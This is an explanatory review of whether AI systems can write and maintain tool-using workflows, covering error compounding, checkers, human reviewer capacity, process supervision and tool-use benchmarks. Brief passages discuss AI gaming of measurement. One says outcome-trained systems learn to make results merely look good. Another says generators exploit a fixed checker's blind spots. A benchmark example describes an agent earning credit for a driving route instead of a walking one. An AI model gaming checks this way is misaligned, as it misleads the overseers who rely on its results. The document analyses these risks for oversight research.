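# Can AI Systems Build and Maintain Their Own Workflows? The Evidence from Tool Use and Program Synthesis

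## What workflows, tools and program synthesis are

A workflow is a repeatable procedure, usually written as code, that fixes which steps run, in what order and under what conditions. For example, a script might log in to a laboratory's website every night, download the new test results and file them under the right patients. Offices used such procedures long before large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. These models can now carry out steps that used to need a person, such as judging whether a medical study is relevant to a question. They can also write the workflow itself, because they can produce code.

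A model on its own only produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are external functions it can call, such as a search engine, a database query or a code interpreter. The developer supplies a list of functions, each with a name, its inputs and a description in words. The model writes a request that names one function and fills in the inputs, ordinary software runs the function, and the result goes back to the model as text. Small choices in a tool's design can matter a good deal. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a coding system that kept making mistakes with file locations after it had moved to another folder. Anthropic's engineers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped.

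An agent is a language model that chooses its next action, often a tool call, after seeing the result of the last one. An agent investigating why a website is down, for example, might read the error log, find a database fault, query the database and then restart it. In a workflow, by contrast, a person or a model writes down the sequence of steps beforehand.

### A literature review in eleven lines

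Take a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. She could read the research in a fixed order, and a program can follow the same order:

```
function review(question, person):
    question = clarify(question, person)
    repeat up to 5 times:
        kept = empty list
        for each study in search(question):
            if screen(study, question, person) = "suitable":
                add study to kept
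        if kept is not empty:
            return summarise(kept, question, person)
        question = widen(question)
    return "no suitable study found"
```

The steps come from Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, which uses them in arguing for supervising a system's steps and not just its results. In the program, `search` is a tool. The functions `clarify`, `screen`, `summarise` and `widen` each hand a short job to a language model. For every study, `screen` puts four questions: whether the study addresses this question or a close relative of it, whether its subjects resemble the person, whether it is a randomised trial or a pooled analysis of such trials, and whether the risk of bias is tolerably low. One "no" and the study is out. If nothing survives, the program widens the question and searches again. Ought's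 list has no limit on the number of rounds; the cap of five keeps the program from running forever on a question that nobody has studied. (Ought concedes that the process is far from a great one.)

An operator is a ready-made step from which people or models assemble workflows. *From Search to Synthesis* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses operators such as "generate", "revise" and "ensemble", the last of which combines several attempts at the same job. Someone who distrusts a single verdict from `screen` could replace it with an operator that collects three verdicts and takes the majority.

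A checker is any automatic process that accepts or rejects an output. Luo and colleagues' checker runs test cases on code and compares other answers with known correct ones. For the iron review, a checker could easily confirm that the summary cites only studies in the `kept` list, but confirming that `screen` was right about the risk of bias would be harder because no answer key exists for that.

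Program synthesis is the automatic writing of a program from a specification, examples or a description in words. Given "2026-03-02 becomes 2 March 2026" and a few more such pairs, a synthesiser should produce a function that converts any date. Writing a workflow is a form of program synthesis. *Learning to Compose for Cross-domain Agentic Workflow Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as code generation. The model receives a question and a description of the available operators, and it returns a program that contains both the order of the steps and the instructions for each model call. However, a workflow may have to be written from a request such as "tell me whether iron would help", which is a less precise specification than the date examples.

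Maintenance means keeping a program correct after its tools, inputs or requirements change. If the laboratory in the opening example redesigns its website, the nightly script looks for a button that is no longer there, and somebody has to fix the script.

### A plan in code against a plan made on the way

An agent could also do the iron review. Given the question and the search tool, it might notice that most of the trials concern pregnant women, rephrase its search, follow up a reference and stop when it had enough. The eleven-line program can't do any of that. But it screens every study the search returns each time it runs, whereas the agent might read three studies one day and twelve the next.

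A workflow can include branches and loops without being an agent. The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) counts a rule such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" as part of a fixed plan, because the workflow's author wrote the branch in advance. It also distinguishes the reusable template (here, the code) from the path that one run takes through it and from the trace, the record of every action, result and cost in that run. A reader can inspect a workflow's template before a run and its trace afterwards. A step-by-step agent also leaves a trace, but it has no comparable plan to read beforehand. An agent can combine the two designs by writing a script for a large job and leaving ordinary software to execute it, as Claude Code does in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*.

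Agents given the same task can act differently from run to run. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on the same 200 questions, ten times each, with three tools for searching, retrieving and answering. Over ten runs of a question, the average number of different action sequences ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Models answered 82 to 87% of questions correctly when they used at most two sequences, and 41 to 65% when they used four or more. Harder questions account for much of that gap, but in three of the four models they don't account for all of it.

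Fixed code is also cheap to run. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built a script and an agent to fetch breast-imaging reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal. The script took 16 seconds per patient, compared with 207 for the agent. It also cost 3 cents per report rather than 19 and was slightly more accurate (98.9% against 96.5%). The agent used a small, inexpensive model, and the portal did not change between the two rounds of the test, a week apart. The comparison therefore doesn't cover a portal redesign, when an agent ought to be worth its extra cost.

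When the finished code needs no model at all, the saving grows with use. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model writes the workflow once and static code then handles each transaction. The paper reports that this approach breaks even after about 17 transactions, and that by the thousandth it has used 57 times fewer tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter model use) than a model that handles each transaction directly. The iron review would save far less, because `screen` calls a model for every study on every run.

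Whether a fixed plan also gives better answers depends on the job. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, built workflows by hand for 19 tasks and compared them with agents that had the same tools and the same underlying model. The workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate, with exceptions. Four of the tasks show the spread (scores run from 0 to 1, with the cost in dollars per 100 problems in brackets):

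| Task | Fixed workflow | Agent | One model call, no tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions on financial reports | 0.75 (0.12) | 0.32 (0.95) | 0.62 (0.14) |
| Work in medical records | 0.87 (0.64) | 0.69 (0.65) | 0.00 (0.22) |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.84 (0.28) | 0.93 (0.99) | 0.52 (0.10) |
| Questions on a small table of penguins | 0.63 (0.21) | 0.72 (0.54) | 0.93 (0.05) |

On the penguins, a single call with no procedure around it beat both designs at a fraction of the price. People had also tuned the workflows on practice problems over about six weeks, so part of the workflows' lead comes from human labour. Workflows that a model writes unaided would lack this tuning and may not have the same lead.

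Fixing the order of steps does not guarantee repeatable behaviour either, because the model calls inside the steps can still vary. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) tested four pairings of a model with a task. Its first harness, which forced one tool at each stage, made runs more reproducible in one pairing and less so in two, and had no detectable effect in the fourth. *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports results more favourable to control. When models received a written procedure one step at a time instead of all at once, the more capable ones followed it 97 to 99% of the time and left a record of each step, but their answers were no more accurate. A small model's accuracy rose by 6.5 points. A model that sees only the current step cannot look ahead, and a sound procedure does not correct poor judgement within a step.

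Yue and colleagues find that fixed templates are easier to inspect and to test on a set budget, but break easily when tools change or a case arises that the author didn't foresee. However, one commenter on Ought's essay doubted that a process of thousands of lines is easier to reason about than a system optimised for a known result. A program of eleven lines is easy to read, but the doubt is reasonable for the programs that models now write.

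### One problem or a class of problems

The review program takes the question and the person as inputs, so it would work equally well for a question about vitamin D and a 70-year-old man. A model could have written a narrower program that searches once for "iron supplements fatigue women" and summarizes the four trials that came back, with no `widen` step because the first search happened to succeed. That program would answer the original question but couldn't be reused for a different one.

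Researchers call a workflow written for a single question instance-level or query-level, and one written for a whole class of questions task-level. For a task-level workflow, the workflow generator (the model that writes the workflow) searches for the single workflow W with the highest average score over a sample of N questions, (1/N) Σ s(W(qᵢ), qᵢ), where s(W(qᵢ), qᵢ) is the score the checker gives W's answer to question qᵢ. For instance-level workflows, the generator writes a new W for each question, and only the score on that question counts.

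In two comparisons, workflows built for individual questions had little or no advantage over a single workflow used for a whole class of questions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, compared the best single workflow from one system with per-question workflows from another, on four standard sets of reading, coding and mathematics problems. The per-question workflows led by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on three sets and trailed by 0.3 on the fourth. Five runs of the single workflow included a correct answer about as often as the per-question workflows gave one, but somebody would still have to pick the correct answer out of the five. *MoFlow* (2026) reports a similar comparison on six benchmarks. Per-question workflows took fewer resources to find, but they used up to 11.6 times as many tokens per problem when run, and they fitted the inputs used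 in the search too closely. Whole-class workflows matched or beat them on nearly every measure.

The problems in these benchmarks resemble one another, and each has a known answer. Real classes of problems are less uniform, and some may not fit the workflow. For example, `screen` accepts only randomised trials and analyses of them, so the review program would find nothing on whether smoking causes cancer in people, because nobody may assign people to smoke for decades. A person who approves a workflow for a whole class can check it once and use it many times, but she is also approving its behaviour on questions she has not seen.

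### Four abilities

"Can a model build workflows?" runs together at least four abilities, and a system may have one without the next.

The first step is calling a tool correctly. For `search`, that means sending a sensible query in the form the tool accepts. If the field takes keywords, for example, the query should not be a full sentence.

Chaining tool calls into a program is harder than making a single call, because each step's output has to suit the next step, loops have to end, and the program has to handle cases such as an empty list. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured something close to this distinction by running six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks with simulated tools. Agents mostly picked the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87 out of 1) but filled in the inputs less consistently (0.69). The differences in inputs were mostly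 harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in the next. Failures clustered where the choice or order of tools varied. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern is more informative than the exact scores.

Writing a procedure for a whole class of questions also requires foresight, because someone has to think of `widen` before a search returns no results.

The last ability is repair. If the search tool changes so that each study's abstract arrives under a new label, the program will probably crash, which makes the problem noticeable. If the tool instead starts to return only the first twenty results, the program will still run but produce a review with studies missing. To repair the program, a system must notice that something is wrong, trace it to the tool, and change the code without damaging the parts that still work. An agent can work around the change and finish one run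 without repairing the stored program.

### Whether systems can do it, and whether a judge can keep up

The first of the two main questions is whether language models, with or without special training, can write such procedures and keep them working. The second is whether the judge, the person who decides whether a workflow or its result is acceptable, can keep up with a system that generates workflows faster than she reads them. She could miss a mistake even in the iron review. If `screen` kept using the question as it stood before `widen` changed it, the code would look almost the same and run without error. But it would reject most of what the wider search found, and "no suitable study found" would look like a finding about the medical evidence when a bug had caused it.

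The evidence on the first question comes from benchmarks, experiments that search for better workflows or train models to write them, experiments on reuse and maintenance, and case reports of large jobs. The evidence on the second comes from field data on how much AI output people review and from studies that count the errors people catch when they judge AI-written programs. Theory bears on both questions, since errors can accumulate from step to step and reviewers have limited time.

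## Theory: accumulated errors, the cost of checking and the limits of a reviewer's time

### Errors over many steps

If a workflow has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole workflow succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step workflow succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps a job can have before its chance of success drops to s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p). The chance drops to one half after about 14 steps when p = 0.95, and after about 69 when p = 0.99. An improvement of four percentage points in per-step accuracy would look minor on a test of single steps, but it lets the job be about five times as long.

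The formula assumes that any mistake ruins the result, which is too strict for many workflows. If `screen` in the iron review classifies 20 studies with 95% accuracy, it will misclassify at least one of them in 64% of reviews, but one weak trial among fifteen good ones may hardly change the summary. A mistake in `clarify` is worse because every later step uses its output, and the formula fits chains of that kind best.

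### What a checker and a retry add

Now suppose a checker runs after every step, catches a share d of the failures, never rejects a correct output, and allows one retry. A step succeeds at the first attempt with probability p. If the first attempt fails (probability 1 − p), the step succeeds only if the checker catches the failure (d) and the retry works (p). Each step therefore succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)dp. For p = 0.95 and d = 0.8, that is 0.988, and 20 such steps all succeed about 79% of the time.

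| After a failed step | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 0.950 | 36% |
| Checker catches 80%, one retry | 0.988 | 79% |
| Checker catches 80%, unlimited retries | 0.990 | 81% |
| Checker catches everything, one retry | 0.998 | 95% |
| Checker catches 80%, but the retry works only 30% of the time | 0.962 | 46% |

Unlimited retries add only two points, because the checker misses most of the remaining failures. Improving the checker helps much more. False alarms also matter, but less. If the checker also rejects 10% of correct outputs and the retry is accepted without a second check, the 79% falls to about 71%.

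The position of the check also matters. Suppose the same checker looks only at the finished result, catches 80% of bad ones and orders one complete rerun when it catches one. The job then succeeds about 54% of the time, and reruns add ten steps of work on average, compared with less than one when each step is checked. This is the best arithmetical argument for dividing a long job into pieces, but it assumes that somebody can build an equally good checker for each piece. For a step such as `screen`, that may be harder than checking the final answer.

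### Are the steps and the retries independent?

Steps are clearly not independent in the agent runs that researchers have labelled. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used records in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In tasks at a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

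When errors cluster like this, the formula underestimates how many runs are free of mistakes. If the chance of an error depended only on the previous step, the software figures would imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run, close to the 5% in the example. Independent errors at that rate would leave 37% of 20-step runs free of mistakes. With clustering, the share is about 54%, because the same number of mistakes falls on fewer runs. But the runs that do go wrong contain more mistakes on average, and only 30.5% of runs with a first mistake went on to solve the task.

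Some of the clustering may come from hard tasks, on which an agent errs repeatedly without one error causing the next. But Sinha and colleagues' experiment isolated the effect of earlier errors on later ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then supplied words one at a time and asked for a running total, so the task required neither planning nor outside knowledge. They then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were also affected. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. A workflow can provide some protection against it by giving each model call only the inputs it needs and leaving out the history of the run.

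Other research examines whether the chance of failure changes as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant rate of failure per minute of human working time roughly fits data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length can reach 99% reliability only on tasks one-seventieth as long. In February 2026 Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the failure rate per minute fell with task length for every model.

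Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that such data cannot show this, because the average failure rate can seem to fall even when the rate within each task is constant. If half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, few agents get far into the hard ones, so most successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If the rate within each task is constant, two runs of a task should both succeed as often as one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. For five frontier models in an older release of METR's data, pairs of runs succeeded together more often than that, which counts against a constant or falling rate. In the newer release, the answer depends on how METR obtained its human times. Zhao also leaves open whether the failure rate rises within a task or human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

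The agreement between repeated runs is more useful to a workflow designer than the dispute about the curve. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous (all successes or all failures), against about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent that has just failed is therefore unlikely to succeed if it tries the same thing again, and the table's last row is closer to that situation than its second. *LEAD* (2026) makes the same point about voting: if a model is consistently wrong on one step, a majority vote over many attempts returns the wrong answer. A retry is more useful when something changes, such as the instructions, the model or the checker's feedback.

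The retry model also assumes that somebody acts on a detected error and that the retry starts from a clean state. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample excludes every run in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered, so the percentages describe only failed runs. Still, d in the formula should count only the errors that a checker catches and the workflow then acts on.

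Adding more AI checkers helps less than it seems to, because they make some of the same mistakes. Two independent checkers that each catch 80% of failures would together catch 96%, but two that miss the same failures would still catch only 80%. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), AI judges chose the better of two responses. Among ten judges built from small open models, the average correlation between errors was ρ = 0.21. By the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different companies were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.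 However, Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference in shared errors between same-company and cross-company pairs of frontier models, so using a second checker from another company may not help much.

The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That seems right. The formula shows why long chains are fragile and where a checker is useful, but its percentages are not forecasts for any actual workflow.

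### When checking is cheaper than producing

Everything above takes the checker as given. Whether anyone can build a good one depends on the job.

Sorting 1,000 numbers takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, but confirming that the result is in order takes only 999, one for each pair of neighbours. The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input, because an empty list would pass the order test. Even with this second test, checking takes little computation and requires no judgment.

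The gap can be far larger for a mathematical proof. Finding one can take years, but once it is written in a formal language, a program such as Lean can confirm that each line follows from the ones before. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, notes that mathematicians already check AI-written proofs this way, much as programmers check code with tests, and predicts that the practice will spread to other documents. Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to decide whether that statement expresses what they wanted to prove.

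A literature review is much harder to check. To confirm that an included study belongs, the judge has to read it, which is most of what `screen` did. To confirm that no study is missing, she has to search again, and doing that perfectly would mean repeating the review. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives similar examples: understanding someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing one.

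The same essay points out that preparation can make checking easier: an answer key or a broad set of tests takes a lot of work to create, but can then be used to check any number of attempts quickly. For the iron review, an expert could classify 200 studies by hand and compare the output of `screen` with her verdicts every time a model rewrites that step. This would measure how well the step works in general, although it wouldn't show whether today's review is right.

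The essay also proposes a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is a conjecture drawn from the history of benchmarks, and people tend to build benchmarks from checkable tasks. But if it holds even roughly, models will improve fastest at the workflows that least need a human judge.

### Programs that no test can settle

Program checking also has a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, such as "always stops" or "never deletes a file". The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.

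The theorem rules out a single checker that works for every program, but many particular programs are easy to check. For example, the cap in the iron review's code shows that it stops after at most five rounds, provided that each search returns a finite list and each call returns. The theorem also doesn't prevent a judge from rejecting a program she can't follow and asking for a simpler one, or for a proof along with the program. In practice, though, a workflow generator may be unable to write a simple program for a complicated job, or may write one that looks simple but contains a hidden mistake.

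Tests are the usual substitute for proof, but they cover finitely many inputs while a program may face endlessly many, so two programs can agree on every test and differ on the next input. If the first search finds a suitable study for every test question in the iron review, the tests never run `widen` and miss the bug that passes the old question to `screen`. When test inputs are drawn at random, it is possible to calculate how likely the tests are to miss a fault of a given frequency. For example, a workflow that fails on 3% of inputs will still pass 100 randomly drawn tests about one time in twenty. The calculation applies to future use only while future inputs resemble the ones in the sample.

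### The reviewer as a queue

A person has to review whatever automatic checks can't cover, and reviewers' time is limited. If 40 workflows arrive for review each day and three reviewers can each handle 10, the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 20 working days, 200 workflows are waiting, and the reviewers would need almost seven days to clear them with no new arrivals.

Delays become long well before arrivals exceed capacity. In the simplest queueing model, workflows arrive at random times, one reviewer takes them in order, and the time she needs varies at random around an average. The average time a workflow spends waiting and under review is then 1/(capacity − arrivals). If a reviewer can handle 10 workflows a day, she returns each one after an average of half a day when 8 arrive daily (80% of her capacity) and two days when 9.5 arrive (95%).

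Rejections make this worse because she has to review the revised workflows too. If she rejects one workflow in five, and rejects revised versions just as often as new ones, each workflow needs 1.25 reviews on average. Eight new workflows a day then require ten reviews, which is all she can do, so the queue grows without limit even though she seemed to have a fifth of her time free.

The model assumes that the quality of review stays constant, which may not be true of real reviewers. In an eight-hour day, the three reviewers could keep up with 40 workflows by spending 36 minutes on each instead of 48. The statistics would then show no queue, but more errors would get through. Measurements of actual review times are in the later discussion of field data.

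In discussing the flood of AI-written papers reaching journals, Monperrus offers the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". He proposes automated checking. A team can also check a sample or change what it reviews.

Suppose that two of the 40 daily workflows (5%) are faulty and that reviewers catch every fault in the workflows they check. If they review 30 at random, one faulty workflow gets through every two days on average. Random sampling gives a good estimate of how often the generator fails, which helps the team decide whether to keep using it. It is poor protection against a rare but damaging failure. To guard against that, the team would need to identify the risky workflows beforehand and review those.

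**Reviewing the script.** When a model changes 400 files by writing one script, a reviewer can read the script instead of the 400 edits. This can save days, and it shows her the rule behind the edits, which is hard to reconstruct from the edits alone. But she can miss a file for which the rule is wrong, perhaps because a name has a different meaning there. If the script calls a model for each file, reading it also won't show her what the model will decide. And a mistake she misses in the script may be in all 400 files. It makes sense to read the script and then check a few of the edits, preferably in the files that least resemble the rest.

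**Delegating to checkers.** A checker that catches 80% of faults and raises no false alarms would reject 1.6 of the 40 workflows a day. If people review only those, their queue disappears, but two faulty workflows a week get through unnoticed. It would be better for reviewers to spend their remaining time on a random sample of the accepted workflows. They could review 28 of the 38, and a fault would then get through about once in ten working days, compared with once every two days with sampling alone. This estimate is optimistic, because people may miss the same faults the checker does. But the team can also use the sample to estimate d, which it can't do from the rejections.

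### Ought's case for supervising the process

Ought's 2022 essay argues that AI developers should build systems for reviewers who check steps rather than results. Its example is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the parts, although nobody had watched a similar telescope do it. Many other questions, such as those about a policy whose effects take thirty years to appear, also have no record of final results to train a system on.

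The proposal is to split a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own. People can demonstrate a short task or judge an attempt at it, and a model can learn from both. The system's designer could do the splitting, or the system could do it and so write its own workflow. Ought expects the second option to scale better, because deciding how to split a task is itself a short task that people can supervise.

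Ought's other reason is that a system trained on final results learns to make them look good to whoever measures them. If results can look good without being good, a capable system will eventually learn to produce such results. The argument is somewhat stronger for the queue, because a generator trained against a fixed checker is rewarded for exactly the faults that the checker misses, so d would fall as training continues.

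Ought acknowledges the main weakness of its approach, which is that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any one metric. End-to-end training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final score, so the parts stop doing the separate jobs people gave them and nobody can interpret them one at a time. Computer vision and language processing both moved to end-to-end training, and the structured systems it replaced are much worse on standard benchmarks.

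Ought suggests that an advanced process-based system could protect its own structured design. One component would propose changes, and another would evaluate them and reject any that raised the score but made a component's purpose less clear. Ought concedes that this works only within a single system and requires a fairly clear distinction between components with a definite role and those without one.

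One reader replied that the maintainers would have little reason to include such a rule, because they would be under strong pressure to improve the results. The reader thought cost was a more likely reason for modular systems to last. A robot maker could buy a general vision network and a general movement network, with the training costs spread across many customers, instead of training one network for a single arm. The commenter who doubted that long procedures are easier to reason about thought people might do better to use their limited attention to describe the desired outcome. A commenter on Ought's shorter summary of its case observed that human brains seem mostly outcome-based and fairly inscrutable, though people do monitor their own thinking and explain it to others.

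The cost argument seems stronger than the self-protection argument, and it fits workflows well. A company that uses the same `search` and `screen` in fifty workflows has a financial reason to keep their roles stable. But using modular parts does not make the generator process-based. A generator trained only on final scores can still write its workflows as code that a person can read step by step, but its training does not reward making those steps easy to understand.

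### Judging a whole workflow from its parts

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, could help a judge who can assess any one step of a workflow but has no time to check them all. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, with one defending the workflow's result and the other trying to show where it went wrong. In a trace of 1,024 steps, the challenger could first name the half that contains the fault, then the quarter, and reach a single step after ten rounds. The judge then decides the case by checking only that step. In the idealised theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle far more kinds of question this way than by reading one side's written proof.

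Finding a specific fault is hard, but confirming one that somebody else has pointed out is often easy, and debate uses this difference. Silence from the challenger is weaker evidence, because it shows that the workflow is sound only if the challenger would have found a fault and had a reason to report it. Current models may not be able to find faults reliably. In Rahman and colleagues' results, the best of six frontier models identified the first mistake in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the terminal runs. A much smaller model that they trained on human labels did better than the frontier models, so the skill seems learnable.

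Debate in this form also requires the fault to be in one particular part. In about 43% of the failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake, and the failure built up gradually. A fault may also lie in the connection between steps. In the iron review's stale-question bug, `widen` and `screen` each do their own job correctly, but the program passes the wrong text from one to the other. To conclude that the whole program is right, the judge needs to know that each part meets its description, that the parts are connected properly, and that the descriptions together describe what she asked for.

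With recursive help, a related idea, the judge has AI assistants check the parts, and those assistants may call on assistants of their own. This spreads the reading, but errors accumulate across the helpers as they do across the steps of a long chain. If her verdict depends on 20 independent helper reports and each is right 95% of the time, all of them are right only 36% of the time. She can reduce the damage by requiring evidence that is quick to check, such as an input on which the workflow fails. She can then dismiss a false alarm in a minute, but she will still miss a fault that no helper noticed.

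## Benchmarks on chaining tools and writing a workflow to order

Toolformer, an early method for teaching a language model to use tools, produced a model that could make single calls but not chain them. The slightly older ReAct let models chain calls, and later methods had them write whole scripts of calls. Researchers now test agents on jobs that take a person an hour or more, and a few test whether a model can write a workflow from a description.

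### From single calls to code

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught a small language model to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. People wrote only a handful of examples for each tool. The rest of the training data came from ordinary web text, in four steps:

1. The model picks places in the text where a call might help and writes several possible calls for each. In a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 people (29%) passed an exam, it might insert a calculator call for 400 ÷ 1400 just before "29%".
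2. Software runs every call and records the result.
3. The researchers measure how badly the model predicts the following words (its loss, L) with the call and its result, with the call alone, and with no call. They keep the call only if min(L without call, L with call alone) − L with call and result ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold they choose for each tool.
4. They train the model further on the text with the surviving calls in place.

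On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the original model scored 7.5% and the trained one 40.4%. GPT-3, about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. However, the filter keeps calls that make the text more predictable, and these are not always useful. A search prompted by the phrase "fast train to success" returned an article about a pop song but still lowered the loss.

The method generated each call independently, so the training text contained no examples of one tool's output being used as another's input. Some questions require this kind of chaining. To find a footballer's current team, for example, a model might first get today's date from the calendar and then use it in a search.

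*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), published four months before Toolformer, did allow chains of tool calls, and it needed no training. A few worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to alternate between writing a thought and taking an action, such as searching Wikipedia. Software returned the result as an observation, and the model wrote its next thought. Agents still follow this loop.

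The early results were mixed. On questions that require two or more Wikipedia articles, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for the same model reasoning without tools. It did better at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%). In a sample of its wrong answers to the Wikipedia questions, none were due to invented facts, which accounted for 56% of the failures without tools. But 47% were due to reasoning errors, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed the method's success in a text-based household game to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, not to the alternation of thought and action.

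In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the single request with a short Python program, an approach they called CodeAct. Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest of ten flights priced in different currencies. With one request per turn, it needs a separate turn for each conversion. With CodeAct, it can store the prices in a variable, convert them in a loop and print the lowest. If the program crashes, the agent gets the error message and can write a new one.

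The researchers tested 17 models on 82 tasks that usually needed several calls to several tools. The best, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% with code and 53.7% with requests in plain text, and code reduced its average number of turns from 7.7 to 5.5. The advantage was less clear on tasks with a single call, which have nothing to loop over. Weak models did poorly even with code, and no open model of the time solved more than 16% of the 82 tasks in any format.

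### One script, many calls

AI companies now offer a version of this as programmatic tool calling. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) explains it with the example of finding which team members exceeded their quarterly travel budget. The team has 20 people, each with 50 to 100 expense items. If the model calls the tools one at a time, it has to read more than 2,000 items and add them up itself.

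With programmatic calling, the model writes one script that fetches the team, the budgets and the expenses, adds up each person's total and compares it with the limit. The script runs in an isolated environment and pauses at each tool call until the developer's software returns the result to the script. The model receives only what the script prints at the end, here two or three names.

In Anthropic's internal tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose less, from 25.6% to 28.5% on a test of finding internal information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a public set of questions for general assistants. HKU SPACE's *Implementing programmatic tool calling on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service also supports the technique. A guide on Mintlify, a documentation platform, covers a 2026 feature that filters web pages with code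 before the model reads them. It gives an average saving of 24% in input tokens and a rise from 45.3% to 61.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of finding obscure facts online, but warns that this model's costs may go up slightly because it writes more elaborate filtering code. The sizes of these gains are uncertain, because Anthropic was measuring its own product and the guide's figures are second-hand, but their direction agrees with the CodeAct experiment.

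Hiding the intermediate results also hides the evidence of a mistake. Anthropic's sample script adds up all the expenses that the tool returns for a person and compares the total with the travel limit, which is correct only if the tool returns nothing but travel costs. If it also returned a laptop purchase, the script would report an employee who had barely travelled as over the limit, and the model would see her name but not the purchase. Anthropic advises against the technique when the model should reason about all the intermediate results.

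### How researchers score tool use

One method compares the calls a system made with a reference list. *FlowScout* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds the longest series of matching calls in the right order and divides its length by the number of calls in the longer list. If the reference has four calls and the workflow makes five, of which three match in order, the score is 3/5, or 60%. Dividing by the longer list penalises both missing and unnecessary calls. A call matches only if its inputs are identical, so "alice" in place of "Alice" would count as an error. A different but equally good route to the answer would also count as an error.

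Researchers can instead check the final result, which allows for different methods, but deciding what to check is difficult. OSWorld 2.0, a test of office work on a computer, gives the example of a task that requires the shortest walking route. If the checker looks only at the places along the way, an agent can earn credit for a driving route.

When a program can't judge the result, another language model often does. Hao and colleagues use one to rate answers for correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity. Their generated workflows beat the closest competitor by 93% on matching calls but by only 18% on this rating, so the choice of score can change how large an improvement looks. The choice also matters for training, because developers can use the same scores to reward a model.

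### Success every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent will succeed again at a task it has done once. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. The reported pass^k is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

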